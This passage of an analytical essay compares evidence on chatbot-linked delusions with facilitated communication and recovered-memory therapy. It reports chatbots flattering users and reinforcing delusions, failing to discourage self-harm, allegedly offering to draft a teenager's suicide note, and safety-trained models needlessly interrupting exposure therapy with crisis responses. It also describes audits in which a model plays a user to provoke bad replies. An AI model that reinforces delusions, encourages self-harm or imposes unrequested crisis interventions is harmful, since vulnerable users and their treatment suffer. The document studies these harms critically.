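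The form's questions may have shaped some results. The most common theme among the deluded users was a belief that the AI was conscious, which appeared in 47 of the 102 reports. But the version for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was "conscious, alive, or a real person". The relatives' version had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the overall figure for previous mental illness, 32%, looks too low. Among people reporting on themselves, it was 55%.

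Onset dates were available for 86 reports, and most fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April 2025 OpenAI released its excessively flattering update and extended ChatGPT's memory across conversations, but they add that the cluster may only reflect growing use.

The dates when the form was open could also explain the six-month cluster. The median length of symptoms in the reports was four months. If people typically filled in the form about four months after their troubles began, a form open from August to February would collect onsets from April to October, whatever OpenAI had done. OpenAI also withdrew the flattering update within days, so the update could explain the cluster only if the harm took months to appear or if later versions remained too agreeable.

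Morrin and colleagues are careful about all this. They describe the findings as "preliminary signal detection" and say that the reports show neither how common such harm is nor whether chatbots caused it. (One of the researchers runs the Human Line Project, and two have received funding from OpenAI for other work.)

### A student with a plan to save Europe

The clinical case report *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. He began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis, then asked it for advice on self-development and gradually confided in it about deeply personal matters.

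Over eight weeks he developed severe mania, a state of abnormally high mood and energy. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from the US tariffs imposed in April 2025. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs, and he wrote to several politicians about them. He entered a psychiatric ward voluntarily, though staff later gave him sedatives against his will. Doctors found no physical illness or drug use that could explain the episode. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

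The psychiatrists conclude that the case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. It offers some support, since the chatbot reinforced the delusion as it developed and the doctors had ruled out the obvious alternatives. But mania often first appears in early adulthood, even in people without a family history, and a student finishing a thesis may be sleeping badly and under strain. Heavy chatbot use could also have been an early symptom, because people entering mania talk more, sleep less and throw themselves into projects. His recovery doesn't settle the matter, because manic episodes usually end. Stronger evidence would be a patient who recovered after giving up the chatbot, relapsed on returning to it and recovered again on stopping.

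The case better supports the weaker claim that a chatbot made an illness worse or delayed treatment. A friend who heard about the stock-market plan might have told him to see a doctor.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

Chatbots have so many users that rare illnesses are bound to begin during use. Morrin and colleagues give ChatGPT's audience as 900 million people a week. Suppose that 25 people in every 100,000 have a first episode of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions) each year. Then even if chatbots had no effect at all,

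900,000,000 × 25/100,000 = 225,000

users would fall ill for the first time in a year, or more than 4,000 a week. The 25 is a round number of roughly the right size, not a measured rate for chatbot users. Incidence varies with age, country and which illnesses researchers include, so the table also gives the result for a much lower and a much higher rate. The last column assumes that only the heaviest-using 1% matter.

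| Assumed first episodes per 100,000 people a year | Expected among 900 million users | Expected among the heaviest-using 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90,000 | 900 |
| 25 | 225,000 | 2,250 |
| 50 | 450,000 | 4,500 |

All of these numbers are far larger than 102. Even if chatbots had harmed no one, the Human Line Project would have received about 100 reports if one in 900 of the people in the smallest full-audience estimate had sent one in, or had a relative who did.

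A short interval between heavy use and illness is weaker evidence that the use caused the illness than it may seem. If 9 million people began heavy use in a given year, and 25 per 100,000 people have a first episode each year, about 350 of them would have one within the next eight weeks by coincidence (9,000,000 × 25/100,000 × 8/52). Some of them would be students with no family history of mental illness.

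Chatbots may still be harmful. If they raised the rate of first episodes by 10%, 22,500 more users would fall ill each year, and a voluntary form would probably still collect about a hundred reports. The number of reports is therefore compatible with either no effect or a very large one. To find out which is true, researchers need rates of illness in a known population, for example from hospital records.

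The calculation also covers only whether people fall ill, not what a chatbot says to them once they have. If a transcript shows a chatbot assuring a frightened man that his family is spying on him, coincidence can't explain what the chatbot said, however his illness began. One authentic transcript is enough to establish that an interaction pattern exists, but not how often it occurs or whether it is still there after the next model update.

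### Why incident databases can't give rates

Several organisations collect reports of harm from AI more systematically. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) examines two public collections, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an association of mostly rich countries. Both collect news stories about particular incidents. They therefore contain many sudden, dramatic events covered in English, and few slow or private ones, such as a man losing touch with his friends over a year of chatbot use.

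The number of entries mixes three quantities:

reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use triples, harm per use halves and journalists become twice as likely to cover a case, reports will triple even though each use has become safer. Responses to the Human Line form can't show the rate of harm either, because the form reached people who believed a chatbot had harmed them and not the users who were fine.

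Mengesha and colleagues tested the databases on conversations in which American users raised suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but only one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. In the AI Incident Database, 12 entries for 2025 yielded an estimate of between 10,014 and 110,025 harms because a few entries did not describe single incidents. One was a statement from OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

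The team then estimated the trend without relying on news reports. They combined figures for chatbot use with OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and with OpenAI's tests of how often its models replied badly. They estimated that such conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that those with a bad reply rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, which means the share with a bad reply fell from 60% to 33%.

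These shares are probably too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on especially difficult conversations and the researchers applied the results to all conversations. They also assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The direction of the trend is more credible than its size, but even the direction is uncertain. When the researchers allowed for errors in their inputs, they gave a 59% chance that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, a 10% chance that the risk was escalating and a 32% chance that the data could not settle the question.

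## Blinded tests and simulated patients: facilitated communication and chatbot audits

Counting cases cannot show whether chatbots cause delusions. Facilitated communication, another practice on Lilienfeld's list, raised a question that is much easier to answer. A facilitator supports the hand or arm of someone who can't speak, often an autistic child, while that person types or points to letters. Whether the method is harmful depends mainly on who is choosing the letters, and a simple test with a few pictures can show this in an afternoon.

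### From Melbourne to Syracuse

Rosemary Crossley developed facilitated communication in the 1970s at an institution in Melbourne, where she worked with Anne McDonald, a young woman with cerebral palsy whom the staff believed to be profoundly intellectually disabled. Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, saw a demonstration in Australia in 1988 and introduced the method in the Syracuse schools. It spread across the United States after he published an enthusiastic article in 1990, according to *Facilitated Communication and Children with Disabilities* (Simpson and Myles, 1995).

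The results seemed astonishing. Biklen described a seven-year-old who, with a facilitator, did schoolwork at or above his grade level, though he had no other effective way to communicate. Biklen suggested that autistic people might have normal intelligence and language but lack the control over their movements to express them. Some people with severe physical disabilities do understand far more than they can say, so his explanation wasn't absurd.

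Then some of the typed messages accused people of sexual abuse. Viadero (1993) reported in *Facilitated Communication Under New Scrutiny* that at least 22 such cases had become public by November 1993. Six of the accusations had led to convictions or guilty pleas, but most had not held up in court. In one case, messages from a 14-year-old girl in New York State accused her father of more than 200 rapes. A physical examination found no signs of abuse. With a different facilitator, the girl also accused her grandfathers, who had both been dead for years. The charges against her father were dropped after ten months, and he put his legal costs at more than $100,000.

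### Two pictures

In the standard test, the facilitator and the child each look at a picture that the other can't see, and the child is asked to type what their own picture shows. Suppose the child sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup. If the typed word is "key", the child must have written it, because the facilitator didn't know the answer. If it is "cup", the facilitator wrote it. Any other word, or none, doesn't show who was writing, since the child may be nervous or unable to name a key.

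Researchers therefore also run trials in which the child and the facilitator see the same picture. If the pair do well on those trials but type "cup" when the child sees a key and the facilitator sees a cup, anxiety is a poor explanation. It might stop the child from typing "key", but it wouldn't explain how she could name a picture that only the facilitator saw.

One early Australian test used spoken questions instead of pictures. Typed messages had accused the family of a 29-year-old woman of sexually abusing her, and the authorities had twice removed her from home. Her usual facilitator then helped her answer 40 questions to which she reportedly knew the answers, under four conditions. Simpson and Myles give the results:

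| What the two of them heard | Woman's questions answered correctly | Facilitator's questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Same question, aloud | 8 or 9 of 10 | Same questions |
| Same question, through earphones | 4 of 10 | Same questions |
| Different questions, through earphones | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Woman heard the question, facilitator heard music | 0 of 10 | None asked |

The earphones clearly made the task harder. But when both wore them, the pair got four answers right when both had heard the question, four when only the facilitator had heard it, and none when only the woman had. Coincidence is unlikely to explain the four correct answers to questions she never heard. Even if a random answer had a 1 in 20 chance of fitting the facilitator's question, four or more out of ten would match in only about 1 in 1,000 such tests. Later checks found that she couldn't recognise the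 letters of the alphabet.

Simpson and Myles also list a 1989 report by the Intellectual Disability Review Panel among the investigations that found no independent communication. So there was controlled evidence against the method a year before Biklen's article made it famous in America.

American researchers soon ran their own tests. Viadero cites a count by Bernard Rimland, the director of the Autism Research Institute, of 38 published studies covering 304 people. Eleven of them showed signs of communicating through the method, and the other 96% did not. A few of the 11 may really have been able to type, while other positive results may have come from lucky guesses or loosely controlled trials.

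Facilitators were mostly sincere, which is why careful observation hadn't exposed the problem. *Controlled Studies*, a catalogue kept by critics of the method, describes experiments by Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow (2003) in which volunteers tried to sense a partner's answers through small muscle movements. The partner was working with the researchers and heard none of the questions. The volunteers still answered the easy questions correctly more often than chance, and gave their partner much of the credit for the answers.

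On 14 August 1994 the American Psychological Association's *Resolution on Facilitated Communication* called the method "controversial and unproved", with no scientific support for its effectiveness. It warned against using typed messages to confirm or deny abuse, or to decide on diagnosis or treatment. It did not ask therapists to stop using the method, and it allowed further research and clinical use with fully informed consent.

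### What the supporters said

Supporters raised several objections to the tests, some of them reasonable. Biklen argued that it was too early to test people who were still learning, and told Viadero that nobody tests people's reading "two weeks after teaching them to read". But families, schools and courts were already acting on the messages, and a child's typing should not be used to support a criminal charge if it is too undeveloped to test.

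Biklen and others also said that testing would damage the trust between facilitator and child. Michael Eberlin and his colleagues designed a study to address this objection. They gave the pairs time to get to know each other, used ten facilitators whom the students already knew, and asked the students about their feelings as well as the names of things. After 20 hours of training, none of the 21 students showed unexpected communication skills. Eberlin told Viadero that his team had hoped to show the method was "a wonderful thing".

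Arthur Schawlow, a Nobel prize-winning physicist whose autistic son used the method, objected that not everyone can name things under stress. Stress could explain a blank or a wrong answer, but not an answer that named the picture only the facilitator saw. Schawlow also recalled his son correctly reporting that a sink was overflowing in another room. This is the right kind of evidence, because the facilitator supposedly didn't know about the sink. But a parent is more likely to remember a correct report than the false alarms, and may have half heard the water.

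### Why the method survived

Twenty years after the resolution, Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014) tested 11 pairs in familiar surroundings with staff they knew and found no valid communication in any of them. *Controlled Studies* also lists this test, and says that supporters dismiss the older experiments as dated while refusing to take part in new ones.

In newer variants such as the Rapid Prompting Method and Spelling to Communicate, the helper doesn't touch the person but holds up a letter board while the person points. The neurologist Steven Novella, writing in Science-Based Medicine, argues that the original problem remains, because the helper can still move the board or give cues without meaning to. Putting the board on a stand would remove much of the doubt. Novella adds that supporters accuse critics of denying disabled people a voice, an accusation that is hard to answer when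 talking to a parent who believes she has just had her first conversation with her son.

The test answered the scientific question quickly, but it had no direct effect on the people using the method. Each facilitator and family had to be persuaded separately, against the evidence of their own experience, and no authority could make all of them stop. By contrast, a handful of companies can change how their chatbots respond to everyone.

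### A patient played by a machine

Researchers can test a chatbot by sending it scripted messages or by having another language model play a troubled user. As in the blinded test, they examine the exchange itself, so they don't have to wait months for an outcome. If several models get the same messages, differences in their replies come from the models or from chance, not from the user.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports the largest such audit of mental health conversations described here. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues combined five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six things a user might want, such as having a belief confirmed or getting help with a risky plan. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times on nine models, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges.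 Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user, with instructions to stay in character and try to provoke a bad reply. It also scored each reply from 1 to 10 on 13 kinds of risk, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation as a whole.

The audit looked especially for replies that would be kind in most conversations but reinforce a specific illness. For example, someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks whether a door handle has contaminated her. The chatbot reassures her and she feels better for a while, but then she has to ask again.

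Average scores for "concerning behaviour" were highest for simulated users with psychosis or mania, and they rose as conversations went on. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for xAI's Grok. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 with 3.02, and Grok 4 had the highest. When the researchers replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer one, the next five replies also became less concerning, but only by about 0.4 points.

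A Claude model had played the user, and Claude models had done the scoring, so the researchers repeated the test of Sonnet 4.5 with GPT-5 in both roles. Sonnet 4.5's score rose to 1.9. This does not rule out favouritism as the explanation for its lead, although the researchers say it does. They compared the new score with the other models' scores from the original audit, and GPT-5 might have scored those models differently as well.

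Clinicians checked some of the automated judge's scoring. Their ratings of individual exchanges correlated with the judge's at 0.49, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Two clinicians' ratings of the same exchange correlated at only 0.41. The judge's ratings therefore matched a clinician's about as well as a second clinician's did, but clinicians often disagreed about which replies were concerning.

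### Replaying real conversations

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used 589 excerpts from real conversations instead of invented patients. The excerpts came from 18 people who said that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. For each user message, the tested model received the real conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers never added that reply to the conversation, so every model responded to the same history. GPT-5.1 judged whether each reply showed any of 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

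| Source of the replies | Delusion-related behaviours | Discouraging self-harm or violence |
|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | 13.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.8% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 63.2% |

The percentages are averages over the behaviours in each group. A single safety score can mislead. For example, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on delusions but hardly ever discouraged harm.

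The drop from 86.2% also exaggerates the improvement. The researchers chose these conversations because the original replies were bad, so new replies would probably look better even if the model hadn't changed, much as clients who start therapy in a bad week tend to improve. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its figure was 50.3%. GPT-5.4's 15.6% is still much lower. But GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so progress wasn't steady.

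When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation history. A test that uses only a short conversation could therefore miss much of the problem.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *“AI Psychosis” in Context*, got a more mixed result. One researcher had played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man, in a long conversation with GPT-5 in which Lee came to believe that the world was a computer simulation. The team then sent five models a new message from Lee, for example about stopping his psychiatric medication, either on its own or after the first 50 or all 116 turns of that conversation. Raters who didn't know which model had written each reply scored its risk from 0 to 3.

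GPT-4o's average risk rose from 0.77 with no history to 2.12 with the full history. Gemini 3 Pro also got riskier. Grok 4.1 Fast was bad even with no history. When a user said that his reflection was a malevolent being, it told him to drive an iron nail through the mirror while reciting Psalm 91 backwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant had average risks of only 0.26 and 0.12, and intervened more firmly as the history grew.

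Moore and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 showed more delusion-related behaviour with longer histories, so the two studies seem to conflict. The most likely reason is that Lee's story got more alarming as it got longer. A cautious model that saw all 116 turns had much clearer signs that he was ill, whereas the messages Moore and colleagues added came from earlier in the same conversation and may have contained few new warnings. Nicholls and colleagues also used only one story and, in most cases, one reply per model to each message, so their division of models into safe and unsafe might not hold for other patients.

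### When the careful reply is the wrong one

Most of these tests reward a chatbot for calming the user or suggesting professional help. Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues argue in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) that such replies can undermine treatment. In prolonged exposure therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients deliberately relive a frightening memory until they learn that they can bear it. A therapist who interrupts to soothe them may teach them that the memory was too dangerous to face.

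Four models responded to 250 moments from synthetic therapy sessions. In one, a client relives a car crash, frozen in front of oncoming traffic. A therapist following the treatment manual would only ask the client to rate their distress. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite told the client to feel their feet on the floor, assured them they were safe and mentioned a crisis line. In another session, it treated the memory of a hostage-taking as an emergency in progress and told the client to obey the authorities at the scene.

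In the 175 scenarios that the researchers classed as close to a crisis, all four models scored at least 0.90 out of 1 for acknowledging distress. For giving a therapeutically appropriate reply, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.90, but the others scored between 0.48 and 0.62. The paper makes more of a collapse in scores at the highest level of risk, which is weak evidence because that level had only six scenarios. (The paper also gives two different scores for Sonnet 4.6 on those six, 0.72 and 0.33.)

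All the judges were language models, and their scores differed widely. One gave an average of 0.52 for appropriateness and another gave 0.90, apparently because the second scored the sessions as ordinary supportive chats. The study also didn't include versions of the models without safety training, so it can't show that safety training caused the interruptions.

Some of the supposed faults may not be faults. In a second test, the researchers added thoughts of self-harm to routine exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, and marked Sonnet 4.6 down when it did the exercise and then checked on the client's safety, as many therapists would.

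Still, the central example is convincing, and it exposes a weakness in the audits. Nicholls and colleagues count concern, calming and referral as signs of safety, so the reply that interrupted the car-crash memory would probably do well on their scale. It might be the right reply to someone reliving a crash alone at night with no therapist. Training a model to do well on such a test could make it safer for that person but worse for the patient doing exposure exercises.

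### What a simulated user can't show

A false accusation typed by a facilitator is harmful in itself once people act on it. A bad chatbot reply may do nothing, because the user may laugh at it, or close the laptop and ring her sister. The number of people harmed is roughly

conversations of a given kind × share that get a bad reply × share of bad replies that harm someone

Audits estimate only the second of these terms, often under conditions chosen to provoke failures. The University of Oxford, where some of the *Nature Medicine* researchers work, warns against reading that audit's results as the rate of concerning conversations in ordinary use. Measuring the third term requires trials with real users, because a simulated user can't lose sleep or stop taking medication.

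A simulated patient may not behave much like a real one either. The clinicians in Weilnhammer's audit thought that 44% of the exchanges read as genuine and only 1% were clearly artificial, but believable exchanges may still be atypical. A model told to provoke a failure will keep pushing when a tired person would change the subject. Real users can also go on for weeks, while the audit stopped after ten exchanges. Stamatis and Hull (2026), who work for the mental health company Slingshot AI, warn that nobody knows how closely simulated test sets resemble what real users write.

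The chatbot in the test may also differ from the one people use. Researchers usually reach models through a developer interface, which can leave out the company's instructions and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out that the apps where people have these conversations are almost never tested. Missing instructions or memory may be another reason GPT-4o looked better in DelusionEval than in the original transcripts.

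*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* also explains that a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful for assessing models once developers train on it. Researchers can write new simulated patients, just as they can give new pictures to a facilitator who has seen the old ones, but they have to keep doing so and rerun the audit at each release. Weilnhammer and colleagues posted their preprint, *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (2026), in February, six months before the journal published the final version. By then, Moore and colleagues were testing GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which are newer than any model in the audit.

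## Lawsuits and surveys: recovered memories, and the chatbot cases in court

Recovered-memory therapy, in which therapists tried to bring back traumatic memories that clients had supposedly buried, was much harder to test than facilitated communication. The picture test of facilitated communication works because the experimenter knows what the child saw. When an adult in therapy remembers a parent abusing her at the age of five, usually only the parent knows whether it happened. No randomised trial showed that recovered-memory therapy harmed people. The case against it came from laboratory experiments on memory, from lawsuits by former patients against their therapists and, much later, from surveys.

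### How therapists looked for abuse

*The Return of the Repressed* (Otgaar, Howe and colleagues, 2019) divides the theory behind the therapy into three claims: people unconsciously push traumatic memories out of awareness (repression), the hidden memories make them ill, and they have to recover the memories to get well. A therapist who believed all three had a reason to search for hidden memories of abuse in a client who had bulimia or depression but remembered no abuse.

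According to *Patients Versus Therapists*, a 1999 article in Psychiatric Times, therapists searched for memories of abuse using hypnosis, interviews under the sedative sodium amytal, dream interpretation and guided imagery, in which the client pictures a scene the therapist describes. Most clients also attended groups for abuse survivors and read survivors' books.

The practice spread in the 1980s, partly for good reasons. Therapists had long ignored child sexual abuse and wanted to make up for it, as some of them recall in Psychotherapy Networker's *How the False Memory Debate Rewrote the Rules of Practice* (2026). The 1988 bestseller *The Courage to Heal* brought the idea to a wide audience. Some therapists diagnosed forgotten abuse from checklists of symptoms that included headaches and acne. If a client doubted the diagnosis, the therapist could say she was "in denial" and count her doubts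 as further evidence. By 1995 nearly a quarter of psychologists in one survey used suggestive methods to look for buried memories.

Some clients went on to remember satanic cults that murdered babies. Police and journalists investigated many of these stories and never found the cults. But most recovered memories were of abuse at home, which is common and seldom leaves evidence decades later. Some of those memories were probably true.

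### Lost in the shopping mall

Psychologists couldn't ethically try to convince volunteers that their parents had raped them, so they tested milder false memories. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the best-known experiment, which Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell published in 1995. Relatives of 24 students supplied three true stories about each student's childhood. The researchers added a false one, in which the student got lost in a shopping mall at about age five and an elderly woman came to help. After reading the stories and doing two interviews, about 25% of the students had adopted the false memory.

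Two later reviews pooled experiments of this kind and arrived at false memory rates of about 15% and 30%. In *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, Brewin and Andrews relied largely on the original researchers' ratings. They found that 47% of participants had some recollection of the false event, however vague, but only 15% seemed to have a full memory of it. In *A mega-analysis of memory reports from eight peer-reviewed false memory implantation studies* (2016), Scoboria and colleagues rescored the reports of 423 participants using a single set of seven criteria, such as whether people described images or added details of their own. They classified 30.4% of the reports as false memories.

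Much of the gap between the 30% and 15% estimates comes from how they define a false memory. *False memories in forensic psychology* breaks the 30% down into 22% with full false memories and 8.5% with partial ones. Without the partial memories, the estimates are 22% and 15%, and the remaining difference probably comes from which studies the reviewers included and who did the rating. The rate also depends on the procedure. Scoboria and colleagues found a rate of 46% when the suggestion contained personal details and participants had to imagine the event, without seeing a photo of it. Brewin and Andrews had called 15% an upper bound. Nash, Wade and colleagues (2016) considered that dangerous in *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories*, because false memories become richer and more common with each interview.

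In a 2023 replication with 123 participants, the rate of false memories depended on who judged what counted as a memory. The researchers judged that 35% had a false memory of getting lost, but only 14% of the participants said they remembered it. Another 52% believed it had happened without remembering it. When Andrews and Brewin reanalysed the transcripts, they found that about half of the people with supposed false memories had described some other occasion that might have been real, and concluded that the true rate could be as low as 4%. Loftus and others replied that genuine memories also contain errors and borrowed details. They could also point to experiments with more unusual events, such as one in which researchers pasted childhood photographs of 20 people into a picture of a hot-air balloon ride, and half came to remember the ride at least partly.

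These rates are hard to apply to therapy. Andrews and Brewin (2016), in *False Memories and Free Speech*, point out that in the experiments a trusted relative appears to confirm the event, whereas a therapist can't claim to have been there. But a therapist may have years to influence a client who already believes in repression, while the experimenters had two or three interviews. The experiments are good evidence that suggestion can create a false memory, but they can't show how many clients left therapy with one.

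### Two waves of lawsuits

At first the courts made the problem worse. From the mid-1980s, people in the United States filed as many as 803 suits against the supposed abusers, mostly for incest, according to Psychiatric Times. The alleged events were usually too old for a lawsuit, but most states changed their rules to allow these cases, so innocent parents already estranged from their daughters could also lose their savings.

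In 1993 the Supreme Court told judges to ask whether the theory behind an expert's testimony could be tested and how often it was wrong. Nobody knew what share of recovered memories was false, so many judges excluded the accusers' experts. Meanwhile, former patients who had stopped believing their memories began to sue their therapists. About 200 such suits had been filed by 1998, some with relatives as co-plaintiffs. The patients typically argued that the therapist had fallen below the accepted standard of care or had never told them that the techniques lacked scientific support.

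In one of two especially influential cases, Gary Ramona, a Californian wine executive, sued his daughter Holly's therapists. Holly had accused him of abuse after treatment for bulimia that included sodium amytal. Ramona asked for $8 million, and in May 1994 a jury awarded him about $500,000. Holly still believed her memories. The case showed that an accused parent could win damages from a therapist even if the patient had no complaint.

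Patricia Burgus sought help for depression after the difficult birth of her second son. At a Chicago hospital, under hypnosis and high doses of medication, she became convinced that she had more than 300 personalities and that her family had taken part in cannibalism and ritual murder. The hospital kept her two sons as patients for almost three years because the staff thought they were involved with a cult. In 1997 the family settled with the hospital and the doctors for $10.6 million, which Psychiatric Times called the largest settlement in the world for this kind of therapy.

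Patients sued late because they first had to stop believing their recovered memories. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2025), in *The recovery and retraction of memories of abuse*, reviewed 17 articles on people who later withdrew their accusations and found that these people took longer to reject the memories than to recover them. Jeannette Bartha, for example, began treatment with a Philadelphia psychiatrist in 1986 and sued in 1994.

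Some therapists think the lawsuits changed their profession more than any argument did. Bill Doherty, who supervised therapists at the University of Minnesota at the time, told Psychotherapy Networker that therapists dropped their convictions quickly "when we're going to get sued or lose our license". This is plausible, but critical books, the false-memory experiments and warnings from the psychiatrists' and psychologists' associations appeared around the same time, so it's hard to know how much of the change the lawsuits caused. Malpractice insurers had an obvious reason to refuse cover for recovered-memory techniques, but there isn't good evidence on how often they did.

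### What clients remember of their therapy

If the suits ended the practice, people who started therapy after the 1990s should seldom report it. Patihis and Pendergrast, in *Reports of Recovered Memories of Abuse in Therapy*, tested this in 2017 by surveying 2,326 American adults online. They advertised the survey as "Life Experiences" so that it wouldn't mainly attract people interested in the subject.

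Of the 1,082 who had been in therapy, 20% said a therapist had discussed the possibility that they had repressed memories of childhood abuse, and 11% had come to remember abuse they had not previously remembered. Among clients whose therapist had discussed repression, 46.5% recovered such memories, compared with 2.3% of those whose therapist had not.

Clients who began therapy in 1990–94 were the most likely to recover memories, at 17.9%, compared with 8.9% of those who began in 2015–17. Therapists' discussion of repressed abuse declined less. About 20% of clients who started before 1990 reported it, rising to 25% of those who started in 1990–94 and a peak of 27% of those who started in 1995–99, just after the Ramona verdict. Among clients who started since 2000, the share has been between 15% and 20%.

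Patihis and Pendergrast reject some sceptics' claim that the suits all but eliminated the practice. Their numbers support that conclusion, although a fall by half is still large. The true fall may be smaller, since people who began therapy in 2016 had had little time to recover memories by the spring of 2017. The survey also has obvious weaknesses. The participants were paid volunteers, about 40% of them lived in New Jersey or Virginia, and some had to remember conversations from forty years earlier.

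The survey also shows why satisfaction reports would have missed this harm. Of the 122 people who had recovered memories, 52 had cut off relatives because of them, and 27 of those had not resumed contact. Yet 93% of the 122 still believed their memories were accurate. If some of the memories were false, most of the people who held them did not know that therapy had harmed them.

*Reports of Recovered Memories of Childhood Abuse in Therapy in France* (Dodier, Patihis and Payoux, 2019) found a lower rate. Of the 551 people surveyed who had been in therapy, 33 (6%) had recovered memories of abuse there. This was as common in behavioural and cognitive therapies, which traditionally place little emphasis on childhood, as in trauma-focused therapies.

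### What clinicians believe

Otgaar, Howe and colleagues pooled surveys that asked clinicians about repression. In the 1990s, 61% believed in it, compared with 76% in surveys since 2010. If these figures are right, belief in the theory grew after the suits and the scientific criticism.

But the surveys asked different people different questions, as a selection shows.

| Year and country | Clinicians | What they agreed with | Share |
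|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, United States | 869 | Real events that people can't remember are repressed memories | 59% |
| 1997, United States | 111 | Repressed memory exists | 58% |
| 2013, England and Wales | 375 | People can block out childhood trauma for many years | 89% |
| 2014, United States | 58 | People often repress traumatic memories | 60% |
| 2018, Netherlands | 492 | Something may block access to a traumatic memory | 93% |

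The British and Dutch surveys asked only whether such blocking is possible, a claim that is easier to agree with. All the Dutch respondents also practised EMDR, a treatment in which patients recall a trauma while moving their eyes from side to side. Without these two surveys, the pooled figure since 2010 drops from 76% to 65%. The American results barely changed between the 1990s and 2014. So the rise may well be due only to who answered and what they were asked, but there is no sign that belief fell.

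The psychologist Chris Brewin raised a more basic objection in *Tilting at Windmills* (2020). A therapist can agree that people repress traumas without believing that they do so unconsciously, let alone that she should search for the memory. When a survey asked members of the public whether people could "deliberately" block out a trauma, they agreed just as often. Otgaar and colleagues replied that they had since asked specifically about unconscious repression, and about 60% still believed in it.

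Brewin also criticised the survey by Patihis and Pendergrast for not asking who had brought up repression, or whether the discussion came before or after the memory. In the French survey, clients raised the subject more often than therapists did. A client who had already begun to remember abuse might well ask her therapist about repression, in which case the therapist's words would not have caused the memory. Patihis and Pendergrast had accepted that their correlation did not prove causation, but argued that a therapist who endorses a client's theory of repression can still encourage false memories.

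Brewin is right on the main point that belief is poor evidence of practice. He cites therapists' reports that they are more cautious about recovering memories than they were twenty years earlier. But some therapists evidently still act on the belief. *In a UK sample, EMDR and other trauma therapists indicate beliefs* (Radcliffe and Patihis, 2025) reports that half of the Italian cognitive behavioural therapists who answered a recent survey question sometimes told patients that they might have traumatic memories they were unaware of. The extreme version, with hundreds of personalities and satanic cults, seems to have become rare, but the milder version probably continues in many ordinary consulting rooms, often under the name "dissociative amnesia", which is an official diagnosis.

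### Garcia, Raine and the cases that followed

Lawsuits over chatbots started much sooner after the product appeared. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to invented personalities. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as its founders and Google. She alleged that her son had become emotionally dependent on the chatbot. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), she also said the chatbot had passed itself off as a friend, a lover and a psychotherapist, and that the company had hardly any means of alerting an adult.

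In May 2025 the judge allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. On 7 January 2026, before any jury had heard the case, the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle. ABC17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not available. Character.AI and the families' lawyers later said they would work together on youth safety.

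Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to draft a suicide note. Their complaint also said that OpenAI's monitoring software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The allegations about ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's count could both be true, since a chatbot that recommends a crisis line can still do harm in other replies.

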